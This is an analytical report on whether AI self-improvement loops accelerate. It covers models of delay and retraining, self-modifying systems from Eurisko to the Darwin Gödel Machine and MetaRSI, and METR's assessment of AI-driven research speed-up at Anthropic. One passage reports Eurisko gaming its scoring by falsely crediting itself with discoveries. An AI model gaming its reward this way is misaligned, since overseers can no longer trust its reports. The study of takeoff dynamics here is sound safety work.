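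People can also lengthen rounds on purpose. In November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced an experimental waiting period at Anthropic. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research that makes later models more capable. The wait would hardly affect a loop whose rounds last a year. In the laboratory with one-month rounds and no people, a two-week pause in every round would cut growth from 4,096-fold a year to about 300-fold. The real effect would be smaller, because older models could keep working during the wait.

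Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait for each new generation of models hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, which he considers optimistic, that six more generations follow once self-improvement takes off. Six such waits total only 12 weeks.

### Delay and the threshold

Burtsev's recursive criticality model, from September 2026, instead puts the delay into a smooth equation. An AI's research ability speeds up progress only after a time τ (tau), the time a gain takes to produce a better system. As described earlier, gains build on themselves if R, the ratio of the boost they give later research to the growing difficulty, is above 1.

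The delay doesn't affect R, so it can't move a loop across the threshold, but it limits how fast gains multiply once a loop is above the threshold. An extra gain can multiply at most R-fold per delay, a yearly rate of ln R/τ, however much research a laboratory does. If R is 1.5 and the delay is half a year, an extra gain can grow at most 2.25-fold a year. Hiring more researchers can bring the laboratory closer to that limit but not past it. Cutting the delay to a month would raise the limit to about 130-fold a year.

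Delay also makes it harder to notice when a loop crosses the threshold. Suppose R has just reached 1.05, and without feedback an extra gain would lose about two thirds of its effect in a year. With a half-year delay, the gain instead grows by about 3% a year, which is too little to notice amid ordinary progress.

A nuclear chain reaction has the same two parts. The number of further fissions each fission causes determines whether the reaction grows, and the generation time determines how fast. If that number is 1.001 and a generation lasts a ten-thousandth of a second, power rises about 22,000-fold in one second. In a working reactor, a small share of the neutrons, less than 1%, emerge late, typically by several seconds. These late neutrons lengthen the average generation to around a tenth of a second, so with the same 1.001, power rises by only about 1% a second, which operators can control.

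The delayed neutrons slow the reaction only because it can't keep going without them. If the prompt neutrons could sustain it alone, it would grow at their pace, and the delayed ones would hardly matter. Human work in AI research may play a similar part to the delayed neutrons. A loop that needs people can already be above the threshold for self-sustaining growth while growing at a human pace. If it later passes that threshold without people's help, it could speed up abruptly. On this comparison, AI improvement can feed on itself while it still depends on people, but it must be independent of them to grow fastest.

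Burtsev simulated the model with a half-year delay and different strengths of feedback. In the model, human-level AI is halfway to the limit of the current approach, and superintelligence is 80% of the way there.

| Feedback strength | Highest R | Years to human-level AI | Years from there to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
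| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

These results are illustrations rather than forecasts, because Burtsev took the 24 years from surveys of experts and chose the feedback strengths to show different kinds of behaviour. Even the weakest feedback, which never crosses the threshold, brings superintelligence forward by 22 years. With the strongest feedback, AI goes from human level to superintelligence in less time than the delay, so the research that produced superintelligence relied on AI that was not quite at human level. A delay limits how many times gains can feed back without limiting how much capability can grow each time.

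R eventually falls below 1 in every run because research gets harder near the limit. A breakthrough that moved the limit could start another burst.

Burtsev also compared ways of organising the research. Rival blocs with 20% more effort than the baseline and a one-year delay reach human-level AI first, after 9.0 years. An open research community with 20% less effort and a half-year delay takes 9.8 years, but then reaches superintelligence in another 2.8 years, compared with 4.4 for the blocs. The two cases also differ in how freely researchers share improvements, so the delay accounts for only part of the result.

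### Training each model from scratch

For today's AI, the most obvious delay is the months it takes to train a new model. In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson estimated that, without retraining, software would have to double about five times for the pace of progress to double, though the figure could be as low as two or above ten. The strong loop in the earlier table of laboratories follows this pattern.

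With retraining, a laboratory also has to halve the training time to halve the length of a round. It can do that by using one doubling of training efficiency for speed instead of for a smarter model. The pace then doubles after six doublings rather than five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. The strong loop would reach infinity in year 6 instead of year 5. If one doubling had been enough without retraining, two would be needed with it, so retraining slows the most extreme scenarios most.

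Davidson also built a simple simulation in which AI suddenly takes over the research while software is improving about ten times as fast as in early 2025. The table gives the number of months until the simulation reaches infinity.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run of 100 days | First training run of 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
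| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Retraining now makes the process two to three and a half times as long, rather than 20% longer. The 20% estimate assumes that companies shorten their training runs gradually as automation advances, while the simulation begins with long runs and very fast research. Retraining would therefore cause more delay if AI took over the research suddenly than if it did so gradually. Davidson concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months unless training runs have already shrunk to a month or less, or much of the progress needs no retraining. Better prompts, better tools and cheaper ways to run a finished model don't require retraining.

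The simulation keeps adding to one long training run instead of retraining from scratch each time, and it takes half the chips away from research to do so. Part of the slowdown therefore comes from sharing chips, and retraining from scratch might slow progress more than the table suggests.

The 20% estimate has the opposite weakness, because it depends on laboratories being able to keep halving training time. Spreading a run over more chips shortens it only up to a point, and Ord expects training time to reach a minimum. Each round also includes work before the final training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, describe that run as the last step of a long process that includes experiments at several scales, making synthetic data and training models that nobody releases. A slow step anywhere in this process would keep the whole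 round long.

The need to retrain probably won't stop progress from accelerating, but it makes an explosion lasting only weeks much less likely. Better evidence would have to come from AI companies. Ord suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

Ord also warns that the absence of an explosion should not reassure us. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed-up never grew, the curve of progress would keep its shape, but each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace. He expects self-improvement to speed up AI capabilities more than safety research or society's ability to respond.

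## Programs that have rewritten themselves

Ord expects a loop that rewrites only the software around a fixed model to run out of improvements quickly. Researchers have built several such loops, and they wrote the first programs that changed their own rules more than forty years ago. All of these systems are small, but they show how much people still contributed and whether a better system also became better at making improvements.

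### AM and Eurisko

In the mid-1970s, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote AM, a program that searched for interesting mathematics. He gave it about a hundred elementary concepts, mostly about sets, and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for creating new concepts and choosing which to explore. One heuristic was to look at extreme cases. Once AM had created the concept of divisors, this heuristic led it to numbers with very few divisors, and so to the primes. It also arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes.

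AM changed its concepts but not its heuristics. As it moved from sets to numbers, the heuristics Lenat had written for sets became less useful, and it found fewer interesting concepts. He concluded that the program also had to improve its heuristics, so he built Eurisko to do this. Eurisko stored heuristics in the same form as other concepts, so one heuristic could change another.

In 1981, Lenat used Eurisko to design a fleet for a national tournament of the war game Traveller. He won, and won again the next year under changed rules. But he had reviewed the program's work about every 12 hours of running time, removing heuristics he thought were bad and rewarding those he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit and Eurisko 40%, and thought neither could have won alone.

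One of Eurisko's heuristics earned almost the highest possible rating by falsely adding its own name to the list of creators of valuable discoveries. Lenat had to put part of the code where Eurisko couldn't change it.

In 1984, Lenat and John Seely Brown explained why making small changes to programs had worked so well for AM and less well for heuristics. AM's mathematical definitions were very short programs, so a small change to one often produced another meaningful definition, while heuristics were much longer and a small change usually produced nonsense. Eurisko could improve heuristics only after people had designed a new language in which small changes often produced meaningful ones. Lenat then decided that his programs lacked general knowledge and started Cyc, a project in which people entered that knowledge by hand.

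So each time the loop stalled, a person supplied what it lacked. This fits the claim that self-improvement levels off without people, but is weak evidence that self-improvement always must. Language models can usually make a sensible change to a long program, which largely removes the obstacle that Lenat and Brown described. Lenat also did not test, in a controlled comparison, whether Eurisko's later heuristics were better than its early ones at producing new heuristics.

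### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) uses tests instead. Its system is a coding agent, made up of a language model and the Python code that gives the model tools and instructions.

Each round starts with an agent chosen from an archive of earlier versions. The choice is partly random but favours agents with high scores and few descendants. The agent reads the records of its test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. If the new version can still edit code, it joins the archive.

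The agents improved their tools and working methods. For example, they learned to view part of a file instead of all of it, and to make several attempts at a problem and choose the best. But the language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the main experiment, never changed, and neither did the tests or the rule for choosing from the archive, which people had supplied.

The researchers ran the system for 80 rounds on SWE-bench, which tests whether an agent can fix real problems in open-source software, and on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. They also ran versions with parts removed.

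| System | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always build on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Always build on the latest agent, with no archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The Polyglot scores come from 50 tasks. On the whole benchmark, the full system improved from 14.2% to 30.7%.

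When the starting agent made every change, the score on SWE-bench still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system. Most of the improvement therefore didn't need recursion. Letting improved agents make the changes added the other 11 points and kept progress from slowing as early. But the size of this benefit is uncertain. Even with 200 tasks, a score of 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and Zhang and colleagues report repeat runs only on Polyglot.

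In the usual picture of recursive self-improvement, each version builds the next. The setup in the last row of the table follows this picture, and it barely worked. One bad change harmed every later version. In the full system, two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents, so the archive was useful partly because it kept low-scoring versions.

The full system's agents also seem to have become better at producing working successors. About 51% of the agents it created could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made every change. But the figure was also 32.5% in a version where agents modified themselves but had no archive, so self-modification alone can't explain the difference.

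Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that codes better is also better at improving itself, because changing its own code is a coding task. This assumption is reasonable, but a higher score doesn't prove it. *What Improves, Who Drives It* cites work on a related system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, in which an agent's own score could poorly predict how well its descendants would do.

The experiment ended when it reached its planned 80 rounds, which took about two weeks on SWE-bench. It is unclear whether a longer run would have brought further improvement, but the researchers consider the fixed language model an inherent limit.

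### Improving the training of models

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, rewrites programs other than itself, but some of those programs help train the models it runs on. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works. A person provides instructions, a starting program, and an evaluator. Language models propose changes to the program, the evaluator tests and scores the new versions, and the best ones become the starting points for more changes.

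According to Google DeepMind (2025), AlphaEvolve made an important routine in the training of Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The routine must therefore have taken up only about 5% of the training time, so even eliminating it would have cut the total by only about 5%. If every new generation of Gemini took 1% less time to train than the last, halving the training time would take 69 generations.

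The loop is also weak because a model that trains faster isn't necessarily better at finding the next saving. Google could use the saved time for a slightly larger training run, but 1% more training would add very little ability. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) therefore distinguishes discovering a better program, which AlphaEvolve did, from changing the agent that discovers programs.

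AlphaEvolve's other savings are also modest or limited to one kind of work. Google Cloud reports that better task scheduling recovers 0.7% of Google's computing power on average. Optimising a routine of the kind used in Gemini now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work. That could matter more to the loop than the 1% saving, because it frees engineers for other research, but the gain depends on how much of their work AlphaEvolve can do. Because these savings are separate, they can't show whether gains grow or shrink from round to round.

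Andrej Karpathy's Autoresearch applies a similar method to the training of a small language model. Garry's List describes its three files. One prepares the data and never changes. Another contains the model and its training code, about 630 lines that an AI agent can edit freely. The third contains the research strategy, which a person writes. The agent changes the training code, trains the model for up to five minutes, and keeps the change if the model's error falls.

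In one run, the agent kept 15 changes out of 83. Fortune (2026) reports that another run produced 20 improvements from 700 experiments in two days. Together, those improvements made a larger model train 11% faster, even though Karpathy thought he had already tuned the code well by hand. The success rates of 18% and 3% don't come from successive rounds of one controlled experiment, so they don't show that improvements were getting harder to find.

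The gain is useful, but the agent that does the research does not change, and the small model it improves is far too weak to replace it. For the improvement to be recursive, someone would have to use the discoveries to train a better research agent.

### Do better systems become better improvers?

A fair test gives the old and new improvers the same starting system and budget, then compares how much each improves the system. Three experiments in 2026 made this kind of comparison.

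In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extended the Darwin Gödel Machine. The original system used a fixed procedure, written by people, to turn an agent's test results into instructions for its next change. The new system could rewrite that procedure too. The researchers evolved agents on two tasks, predicting whether conferences would accept research papers and designing rewards for training simulated robots. They then kept the evolved improvement procedures fixed and gave them 50 rounds to produce an agent for a new task, which was grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems.

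The evolved improvers raised the score from 0 to 0.63, while the original improver left it at 0. Transferring only the part that makes changes gave a gain of 0.62, compared with 0.10 for transferring only the part that does tasks. So the improvers had become better at improving other agents. Among other things, they had learned to keep records of past scores and notes on what had worked.

But the size of the gap is misleading. The original agent scored 0 because it didn't give its answers in the required format, and part of the evolved improvers' gain came from fixing that. The advantage also largely disappeared when the improvers could keep rewriting themselves for longer. Over 200 rounds, the evolved ones reached 0.64 and the original reached 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. On coding, the system did about as well as the original Darwin Gödel Machine. The researchers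 don't claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the second experiment, in which a system called AIDE² rewrote the code of an AI research agent. It kept a rewrite only if the new agent did better on hidden tests with the same budget. In eight days without human help, it tried 99 rewrites and kept seven. The agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, higher than the 0.749 scored by an agent that engineers at the company Weco AI had developed over two years.

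These gains carried over to four benchmarks not used in the run, where the final agent matched or beat the engineers' agent. It had learned to send the language model short summaries instead of its whole history, which left more of the budget for experiments. In Tadepalli's terms, this was at least partly a gain in efficiency, since the same model did more research for the same money.

Improvements became less frequent as the run went on. The first two took six attempts, the next five took 79, and the last 14 attempts produced none. The run couldn't show whether better agents are also better at improving agents, because the engineers' agent proposed every rewrite. To find out, Srikanth and colleagues ran what they call an ignition test. They put an agent from the middle of the run in charge of further rewriting and compared it with the engineers' agent. Each rewrote the same starting agent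 in three runs of 50 steps.

The average final scores were 0.780 for the evolved agent and 0.782 for the engineers' agent. The evolved agent came close to its final score after about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the engineers' agent, but the researchers consider three runs too few to draw a conclusion. All these runs ended near the original run's score of 0.778. The tests or the fixed model may leave little room above that level, in which case even a much better improver could raise the score only slightly.

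The third experiment showed a clearer difference. In *MetaRSI / RSI2*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a system that can change a model's training data, its scaffold and some of its parameters. The model, a version of Qwen3.5 with 35 billion parameters, performs every role in its own improvement. After each round, the system can also rewrite its methods for choosing and proposing changes. The table shows the average gain on four benchmarks, in percentage points, with and without this rewriting.

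| Round | Improver stays the same | Improver rewrites itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 7.2 |
| 3 and 4 together | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| All five | 20.7 | 26.2 |

In round 2, both improvers worked on the same system, so the rewritten one was better under these conditions. The comparison somewhat overstates its advantage, because the researchers separately counted the resources used to rewrite the improver.

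Even so, the gains shrank quickly. From round 2 to round 5, each round's gain averaged about 58% of the previous round's with the rewriting and 52% without it. If the 58% pattern continued, all later rounds together would add only about two percentage points. The slowdown isn't mainly an effect of the percentage scale, because the average score rose from 40% to only about 66%, well short of the maximum, and growth in the ratio of successes to failures also slowed, from about 56% in the first round to 6% in the fifth.

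People had built the system and chosen the benchmarks, but no step in the improvement rounds needed their work. Progress still slowed down, even though the improver became better at its job. This is evidence against the claim that independence is sufficient for an explosion.

Tan and colleagues attribute the slowdown to a lack of new information. They call a system like theirs an amplifier, which can make better use of what a model already knows but needs outside information for anything new. As in Zenil's experiment, the outside information doesn't have to come from people.

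The three experiments mostly used tasks whose results are easy to judge. Tan and colleagues counted 55 improvement loops across 22 fields. In 53 of them, the field's standard way to check work was a computer test, a simulation or an attempt to reproduce a published result. This evidence therefore has little bearing on research that depends on expert judgement.

### When the model changes too

A plateau reached with a fixed model doesn't show where a loop would level off if the model also improved. Zhang and Hu's team ran a small test of this by putting different language models into the starting agent and the best agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run.

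| Language model | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

The newer Claude model was no better than the older one in the original scaffold, but it did much better in the evolved one. The combined gain from improving the model and the scaffold can therefore exceed the sum of the separate gains. But the best agent from the Polyglot run, which the researchers had tested with o3-mini as it evolved, raised both Claude models' scores on that benchmark by only about one percentage point.

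Later systems have scored much higher. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists one that reached 78.3% on a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks with the newer model Qwen3.6. But that system used a different model, tasks and method from the Darwin Gödel Machine, so the difference in scores doesn't measure how much better the loop itself has become.

Tan and colleagues did train their model's weights, so a completely frozen model can't explain their shrinking gains. But they trained only a small set of added weights, and they started every new version from the same base model. A full test would have an agent develop better ways to train models, use them to train its own successor, and put the successor in charge of the next round. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper leaves this for future work because it would take so much computing power. AI companies have that computing power, and they already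 use their models to help build the next ones.

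## Measurements of the loop at AI companies

Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic investigating how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The team thought AI caused most of the increase. The assessment is the best public evidence on whether the loop works at a leading company, but outsiders can check little of it because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

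### Inside Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. The data included models that Anthropic had never released. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) explains that these models are placed on the same timeline as the public ones by the date when most employees could first use them. METR did not try the unreleased models itself.

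Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could see a steady trend with one sudden jump. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

The 1.9 comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, METR estimates a speed-up of about 2, but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

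METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has risen from 1 to 2, AI would have added 0.8, and the pace without it would be 1.2. If the pace has risen only to 1.3, AI would have added about 0.24. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, though it thinks factors other than AI probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025.

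The team also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself. Anthropic's researchers saw only "signs of life". If METR is right about the cause, AI roughly doubled the pace of progress while people still did essential work. That falls short of an explosion, but it would show that progress can speed up well before the loop is autonomous.

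Anthropic said it redacted information that could help other developers move faster, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says Anthropic also redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. Cotra works at METR but did not see the unredacted version. Outsiders are therefore least able to check the 80% figure, which matters most for the question of a feedback loop. It is similarly hard for them to check METR's finding, reported by Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

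Anthropic's own estimate had been close to METR's. In its public risk report in August, the company said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa reports that the private version had a central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. These estimates are too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Whether the speedup had reached 2 mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the July models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment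 that the company had already crossed it.

### A share of the work is not a speed-up

Anthropic has also published figures on how much code Claude writes and how much its engineers ship. The Decoder reported that in the second quarter of 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code going into the company's production systems, and engineers shipped eight times as much code per day as in 2024. According to Infobae's report on Anthropic's October securities filing, Claude wrote over 90% of code contributions in September, and daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. These figures measure the volume of code, not its usefulness.

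For research as a whole, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" is meant to be stronger than "helped". Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes the difference as who makes the consequential decisions, such as which direction to take the research. People still supervised the work that Claude led. Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led each piece of work, so a bias in those models could raise or lower the figure, but a modest, constant bias could not produce such a large increase.

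But Claude doing 26% of the work doesn't mean the company makes 26% more progress. If Claude took over a quarter of the company's existing projects and did them as well and as quickly as people had, nothing would speed up unless those people found other useful work. If people kept doing everything they did before and Claude's projects were extra, the company would get 35% more work done, but the extra projects might be ones that nobody had thought worth doing.

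The volume of code can grow much faster than AI progress. Code per engineer rose from 8 times the 2024 level to more than 45 times in a single quarter, and no measure of capability rose that sharply. OpenAI measures how long its agents run. Li and colleagues cite its report that by mid-August 2026 agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. Running time is an input to research, like hours worked, and OpenAI notes that its computing power was also growing and that human direction still mattered.

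In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's survey asking staff how much faster they work provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR objected to the sample and the wording of the questions, among other things, and its own earlier research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

Cotra nevertheless thinks that Anthropic's researchers must be much more than twice as fast. Capability comes from better algorithms and more training compute. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for capability to improve twice as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and chips for experiments. If labour and chips matter equally, the speed of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to rise four- to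 ninefold. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, so she raises her guess to about tenfold. Anthropic employees informally report about twelvefold.

The agreement is encouraging but not very strong evidence, because the calculation depends heavily on how much labour matters compared with chips. The first step would need a 2.5- to 4.3-fold increase if labour had three quarters of the weight instead of half, and a 16- to 81-fold increase if it had a quarter. Still, Cotra's argument explains how a company could produce 45 times as much code, have employees who feel 12 times as productive, and improve its models only twice as fast.

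### The capability index and time horizons

Epoch AI found that the best score any model had achieved on its index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with more reinforcement learning, which trains models on the results of their own attempts. Scores from before 2023 are very uncertain.

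Progress on this index had already nearly doubled in speed once, almost two years before Claude led even 1% of Anthropic's research. A new training method seems to have been enough to cause that speedup, and the pace then stayed near its new level. A second doubling is therefore not by itself a sign of feedback, and METR's claim depends on its evidence about the cause.

The latest public scores are consistent with faster progress but don't prove it. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174 points, above the earlier trend. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 154 a year before, with an interval of about 152 to 158. The gain was therefore between 16 and 22 points, if we ignore the uncertainty in the newer score and any changes to the index. The low end is barely above 15 points a year.

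METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold a year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The earlier doubling time was four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), so the growth rate has risen by only about 11%.

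The difference between doubling times of 3.6 and 4 months is too small to mean much. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the difference between 3.6 and 4 months is itself only about 10%. The horizons are much less certain, and a systematic error as large as the variation between people could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. Time horizons are therefore good evidence of very fast exponential growth but weak evidence that it is accelerating.

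The measurements are also better evidence about checkable tasks than about research judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI likewise found acceleration on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. It found no acceleration on another test, WeirdML V2, but had only about a year of earlier data for that test.

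In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) thinks that these benchmarks are a poor guide to real work. He compares them with OpenAI's and Google's figures on the tasks their own employees give to AI, using the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. The task lengths that forecasters infer from Epoch's index are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the AI 2027 scenario, an influential forecast of rapid AI progress, the ratios are 111 and 114.

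This is a serious objection to reading a benchmark horizon of a day as the ability to do any day-long job, but a weaker objection to the forecast of rapid growth. If real-world horizons were 33 times shorter but doubled just as quickly, they would lag by five doublings, or about 18 months. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, because between June and October 2026 OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations. If that continues, the benchmarks are overstating growth as well as ability. But the data cover only four months at one company, and employees may give AI harder tasks as it improves, which would slow the measured growth.

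### Acceleration depends on the scale

Whether progress accelerates can depend on the units used to measure it. Toby Ord gives an extreme example about reliability, in which an AI's accuracy rises by five percentage points a year.

| Year | Accuracy | Tasks attempted per failure | Growth in tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 5 | – |
| 1 | 85% | 6.7 | 33% |
| 2 | 90% | 10 | 50% |
| 3 | 95% | 20 | 100% |
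| 4 | 100% | infinite | infinite |

The middle column is a straight line and the next column has a finite-time singularity, though both describe the same AI. In year 4, the AI only stopped making mistakes on this set of tasks. Similarly, a model that completed more than half of the tasks at every length would have an infinite time horizon, even if it were only slightly better than the model before it.

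Equal proportional increases in the horizon may not be equally hard to achieve either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. An AI that improved steadily would move through the first range quickly and then appear to slow down. This can't explain the rapid growth since March 2025, when the horizon was already about an hour, but it makes comparisons with earlier years unreliable.

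A capability index has the same problem. If every point multiplies an AI's research ability by the same factor, 15 points a year is exponential growth and a rise to 28 points a year is acceleration. If every point adds a fixed amount of ability, a steady 15 or 28 points a year is linear growth. Pretraining loss, a model's error at predicting text before its later training, doesn't require a choice of benchmarks, and Kaplan notes that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. But one still has to decide how much a given fall in loss is worth in research ability.

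The best scale for measuring the feedback loop is AI's effect on research. Cunningham and colleagues took this approach by estimating how much more productive AI research becomes with each additional point on Epoch's index.

### A speed-up is not yet a self-sustaining loop

A loop can double the pace of progress even if it can't sustain acceleration. In the standard model with growing computing power, a loop whose returns ratio r is below 1 multiplies the pace by 1/(1 − r), after which the pace levels off. An r of 0.5 therefore doubles it. METR's result is consistent with a loop well below the threshold of r = 1 that is still approaching its new steady pace, and also with a loop that has passed the threshold.

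A rough calculation from the published figures favours the weaker loop. If a point on Anthropic's index is worth about the same as one on Epoch's, 1.9 times the earlier pace is about 28 points a year. If AI gave Anthropic's researchers no help at the start of that year and made them 12 times as productive by the end, each point raised their productivity by about 9%, the same as Cunningham and colleagues estimated. They calculated that acceleration without more outside input needs a gain of at least 15% per point, which would make researchers about 50 times as productive over 28 points. If AI was already helping at the start of the year, as it surely was, the gain per point is below 9%. Research also needs chips, so the gain for research as a whole is smaller still.

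Both figures rely on employees' impressions of their own productivity, so neither independently confirms the other. The gain per point may also be rising, as Cunningham and colleagues suspect. Cotra thinks that further automation will speed researchers up more and more, and that a naive extrapolation of this compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. Her extrapolation holds only if each gain in capability contributes more to research than the next gain takes to achieve, and a single doubling of the pace isn't enough to show that it does.

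Even an ideal observer would need time to find this out. The detection test by Li and colleagues, described earlier, assumes a loop with an r of about 1.39. The table compares the earlier case, in which each idea improves software by 5%, with one in which each idea doubles it. The last row assumes that software initially doubles about every four and a half months.

| | Each idea adds 5% | Each idea doubles software |
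|---|---|---|
| Ideas needed to tell | about 45 | about 9 |
| Improvement by then | 9 times | 512 times |
| Share of the expected time to the singularity still left | 42% | 9% |
| Expected time left | 7 months | under 2 months |

An observer gets an earlier warning when ideas are small, because there are more of them to time. The evidence grows roughly with the cube of the number of ideas. If each idea is an eighth as large, the observer needs only four times as many ideas to decide, which takes half as many doublings of software.

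Unlike this ideal observer, METR had to estimate the original pace, and its estimate of the speed-up depends on the method it uses. Li and colleagues suggest, without proving it, that an observer who doesn't know the pace would need about 1.6 times as many ideas. In the 5% case, that is about 71 ideas, by which point software would be 32 times better and only about a quarter of the expected time would remain. If nobody knows how strong the feedback might be, no fixed number of ideas is enough, because a weak enough acceleration looks like steady growth.

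Outsiders see even less because AI companies release models in a few large steps each year. Public evidence therefore resembles the right-hand column more than the left. METR's access to unreleased models is valuable partly because it adds data points between releases.

Detecting the acceleration would still not reveal how long it would continue. In the model with doubling-sized ideas, even an observer who knew every parameter could say with 90% confidence only that the singularity was about 2 to 7 current doubling times away. If software doubles every four and a half months, that is 10 to 32 months. These figures illustrate the model and don't forecast real AI.

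### What would separate the loop from its inputs

Accelerating revenue can look like feedback when there is none. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so part of the acceleration came from Anthropic's growing share of the total. If one company grows 3.5-fold every year and another, starting at a tenth of its size, grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, though neither company's growth rate changes. An index that tracks the best model from any company can also accelerate in this way when a faster-improving company takes the lead.

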